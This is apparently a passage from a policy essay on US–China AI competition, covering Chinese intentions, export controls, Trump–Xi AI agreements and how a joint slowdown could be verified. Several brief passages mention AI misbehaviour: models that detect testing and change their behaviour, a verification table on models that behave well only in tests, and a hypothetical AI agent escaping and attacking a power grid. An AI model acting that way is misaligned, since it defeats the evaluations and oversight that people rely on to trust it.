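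Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The argument's history in Washington gives this some support, since the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI cited no Chinese plan to build one. But the story could still be true, whoever promotes it. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, also thinks the word "race" oversimplifies. Yet he finds racing "more baked into the dynamic" in China than in the United States, where he thinks politicians mostly use the idea of a race to justify policies after the fact.

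The best-known evidence on the other side is the Alibaba plan that the American Enterprise Institute cited against a moratorium. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced it as a roadmap towards superintelligence. The plan shows that someone important in China is aiming for superintelligence, but Alibaba is only one company, and its investment of more than $53 billion is small by American standards. Chan cites estimates that American spending on data centres and other computing infrastructure will reach $1 trillion or more in 2027.

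Chinese models also show that the country could compete if it chose to. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat model on Chinese chips, so American export controls can't stop Chinese developers altogether. Chan expects China to innovate faster than the United States in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, because it has the factories to make them and can collect data from their use. If decisive power depends on machines as much as on software, China could be a dangerous rival without aiming for superintelligence.

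China is competing hard in AI, and at least one of its largest companies says it wants superintelligence, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing for a decisive capability. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's claim that China will make an extraordinary effort once it recognizes the importance of AGI, but Waller's claim that Xi "has been building a superweapon" looks much weaker.

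### Whether American racing would make China race

The best evidence that American policy changes Chinese behaviour comes from export controls. Chan thinks they work in the short term, because they limit the computing power Chinese labs can use to train large models. Over time they have also pushed China to try to reproduce almost the whole semiconductor industry at home, from lithography machines to chemicals and design software. He doubts that it will catch up fully, since the leaders are also moving fast, but it may make chips good enough to run AI on a large scale. It is also linking more of its weaker chips together and finding ways to get more from each one.

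Edelman asks whether the United States has created "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He says Xi would have called for Chinese-made chips anyway, but might not have had enough support at home to pay for them without American restrictions. Edelman admits we may never know. China's weak demand for the H200 suggests that the effect is hard to undo, because China kept trying to replace American chips after Washington offered to sell better ones.

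However, export controls are only part of racing, and Amodei wants them as part of a slowdown. China's response to them shows that it will spend heavily to escape dependence on a rival, but not that it would copy an American rush to build superintelligence. Still, a government that feared dependence on American chips would have even more reason to fear an American superintelligence.

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in 2026 and tried to explain how the contest looks from there. Chinese people remember a "century of humiliation" in which technologically stronger powers defeated and exploited their country, and he thinks China is determined never to fall behind again. Chinese readers see Amodei's wish for an "eternal 1991" as an American attempt to inflict the Soviet Union's fate on China. Labenz also reports that nobody he met in China described AI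 as a race.

His account is useful but limited. His sources spoke on condition of anonymity, and they had reason to give an American visitor a reassuring picture. Anthropic also sponsors his podcast, although he disagrees with the company over chips.

If Labenz is right about China's history, China wanted technological strength before Americans began arguing for a race, and would still want it if America slowed down. American restraint could remove one reason for China to hurry but couldn't guarantee that China would hold back. A careful American company that achieved a dramatic breakthrough might alarm Beijing as much as a reckless one. The claim that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely is well supported, but the evidence doesn't establish that China would race only if America did.

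### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which asked the leading AI labs to slow or pause frontier development, provided that labs in several countries stopped at the same time and could check on one another. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, was sceptical. It pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares three days before calling for a pause, and had released two powerful models five days after the call. The company could warn the public and impress investors at once by describing how fast its AI was improving.

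A month later Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he acknowledged AI's debt to Dartmouth, the American college where researchers launched the field in 1956. He also criticised "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials usually make about American technology restrictions. The podcast's notes cite Matt Sheehan, who published an annotated version of the speech, for the point that Xi's words matter partly because lower officials can cite them when they want to act. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, mostly in the Global South. This looks like a bid for influence over how the world uses and regulates AI. That again fits Chan's account better than it fits a sprint to superintelligence.

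Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay, calling the proposed slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had made it easy for Beijing to respond this way by warning against a Chinese lead in the same essay.

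Li Yuhua (2026), in a commentary that the Chinese business site Huxiu republished, compared a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history to which a general invited his rival, intending to have him killed. Li wrote that if China joined, American methods for testing models and monitoring computing power might become the international standard and limit China's ability to catch up. If China refused, Americans could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for safety.

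This is a reasonable objection to Amodei's plan, which would slow frontier AI development while using export controls to keep China behind. But like Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, it is about motives and doesn't show that AI is safe. An offer that let China keep its relative position, or gave it something in return, would test whether Beijing objects more to slowing down or to staying behind.

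#### Did Xi promise to put nothing in AI's way?

Trump claimed on 14 September that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. The closest thing to such an announcement is a statement Guo made at a press briefing that day. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) also reports that both leaders had rejected a slowdown, and quotes Guo for the Chinese side. But Guo is a spokesperson, and he was attacking the way Americans talked about AI, not every possible limit on it.

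But at the White House ten days later, Xi said that the world's two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reports. China already has binding rules on some uses of AI. Trump's claim therefore looks false, although Beijing did rebuff the American companies' proposal.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Both governments fear terrorists and criminals, so this was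 an easy place to begin. Before the Beijing meeting, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had similarly argued that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

In September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the dialogue is specifically about superhuman AI. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026)).

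After Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected combining efforts with China "because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). On 29 September, the day he signed a safety accord with American companies, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt those companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

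Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he announced that both presidents wanted humans to take part in every military decision that uses AI. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

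None of these agreements requires anybody to slow down or admit an inspector. The incident channel could still be very useful. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and broke into an American power grid, officials in Washington might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick warning from Beijing could prevent a war, if those officials believed it. The pledge on military decisions is harder to rely on, because neither country can see what software the other uses in its command posts.

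The record is also evidence against the idea that the United States would hold back if China were willing. In public, Trump has rejected joint restraint more plainly than Xi has. Xi gives up little by calling for safety, since China is behind and would benefit from rules that bind the country ahead, and he hasn't offered to stop anything. But the United States could test whether China would accept restraint by making a specific proposal, and the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting to.

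### What an agreement would have to check

A stricter agreement would require inspectors to see more. To check a halt to the largest training runs, each side would need to know where the other's advanced chips are and what they are being used for. Pacing would be harder to check, because a company could legally use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research or do a limited amount of work on better models, and inspectors would have to tell these uses apart.

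| What to check | Available or proposed means | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Satellite images, electricity records, chip sales | Use smuggled chips, many small sites or rented chips abroad |
| Training runs | Inspectors on site, computer logs, devices that monitor chips | Disguise training as customer work or move it to a secret military site |
| Safety tests | Outside evaluators, shared test methods, secure hardware | Show inspectors a different model, or one that behaves well only in tests |

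Large data centres are the easiest to find, because one that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines, cooling equipment and months of construction, all visible from satellites. Governments can also track many of the most advanced chips when they are sold, because only a few companies make them. China's effort to build its own chip industry will make tracking sales less useful, because American officials won't have Chinese companies' sales records.

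A single training run can be done at a site much smaller than those that attract attention. According to Li Yuhua, Colossus One, a SpaceX data centre that Anthropic uses, has a capacity of more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a reasonable rate for recent models, the whole site could complete 10^26 calculations in about two weeks, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A tenth of the site, using about 30 megawatts, could do the same work in a little over four months. A data centre of that size would be hard to distinguish from the many that serve banks, shops and video companies.

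This makes one hidden training run look feasible, but staying at the frontier also takes computing power for thousands of experiments before a final run. A secret programme could probably produce a strong model much more easily than it could keep pace with an open industry. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a programme, though, since they have misjudged the computing power behind even the models that Anthropic sells openly.

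The Fudan University essay lists other ways a breach could go undetected. Outsiders can't detect a new algorithm the way a satellite can detect a missile silo. A company can say it has slowed down while still improving its models internally, and governments can hide work in classified systems. The essay also notes that nobody has yet agreed on common verification standards or created an independent body to apply them.

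Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A safety test could therefore mislead both countries even if a Chinese company honestly let American inspectors run it. Inspectors would also want access to a company's most valuable secrets. Labenz suggests using "confidential computing", in which secure hardware runs an agreed check and reveals only the result, so that each country could confirm the other's claims without seeing its models. The notes to his podcast name a device by the company Amodo Design as the closest existing technology. Labenz doesn't expect such arrangements in the immediate future.

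#### How good the checks must be

Anthropic's June proposal cited the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for verification. Fudan University replied that missiles change slowly, while developers may release several generations of AI before diplomats finish a treaty. This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of banned capabilities into an agreement. It applies less to limits on computing power that technical experts could revise every few months.

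The university also argues that no pause could cover thousands of start-ups, laboratories and open-source programmers. A pause may not need to cover them yet, because very few have enough computing power to train a frontier model. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to change this eventually, so checks on large data centres would probably only give safety researchers more time, as would deterrence by sabotage.

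Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every breach immediately. Suppose the United States and China both stopped when American models were six months ahead, and China then secretly continued at its usual speed. If American inspectors found out within three months, China would still be at least three months behind when the United States started again. But if AI had begun to automate AI research and China were moving at ten times the usual speed, three secret months would amount to two and a half years of progress, so an agreement would be safer if it came before AI research sped up that much.

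China has no lead to protect it if the United States cheats. Three months of cheating would add three months to the American lead. China would therefore have reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States needs, or to ask for something that narrows the gap, such as more chips.

### Whether China would keep its word

Some people who know China well are hopeful about cooperation. Labenz argues that China has a real culture of AI safety, with research much like the West's, and that it would rather avoid an arms race. He proposes that the United States trade chips, and perhaps some chipmaking knowledge, for Chinese expertise in batteries, solar power and robotics. He also wants the two countries to keep using similar methods and hardware, so that each can judge roughly how capable the other's AI is. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for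 cooperation on AI "promising", though only three weeks later it published its doubts about a pause.

A shared concern about safety is a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't show that China would comply when cheating became tempting. Under Labenz's bargain, the United States would also give up part of its lead before anybody knew whether China was keeping its side. An advocate of racing could reasonably ask that inspections begin before China gets the chips.

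John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes that "the other guy is going to slow down too". This is the trust dilemma again. For American restraint to make sense, the chance that China will also hold back may need to be anywhere from one in nine to more than two in three. Verification raises that chance and also makes cheating less attractive, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it can't count on gaining a lead.

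China has never been party to an AI agreement that was verified, so its record on AI agreements is no guide to whether it would keep one. Its political system makes secret breaches easier than they would be in the United States, where employees can talk to journalists and members of Congress. But China has less computing power to hide, and it would lose badly in an open race if the United States responded to a breach by restarting at full speed. If inspectors could reliably monitor the largest sites, China would probably have good reason to comply as long as it thought it was behind and believed the United States was complying too.

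That last condition may be as hard to secure as any Chinese promise. Chinese inspectors would ask to see American data centres, possibly including some that run classified military work. They would also want to know whether the current president or a later one might withdraw. If the American government refused to admit them, it could not fairly conclude that China would never have agreed to a joint stop just because China had refused to stop unilaterally.
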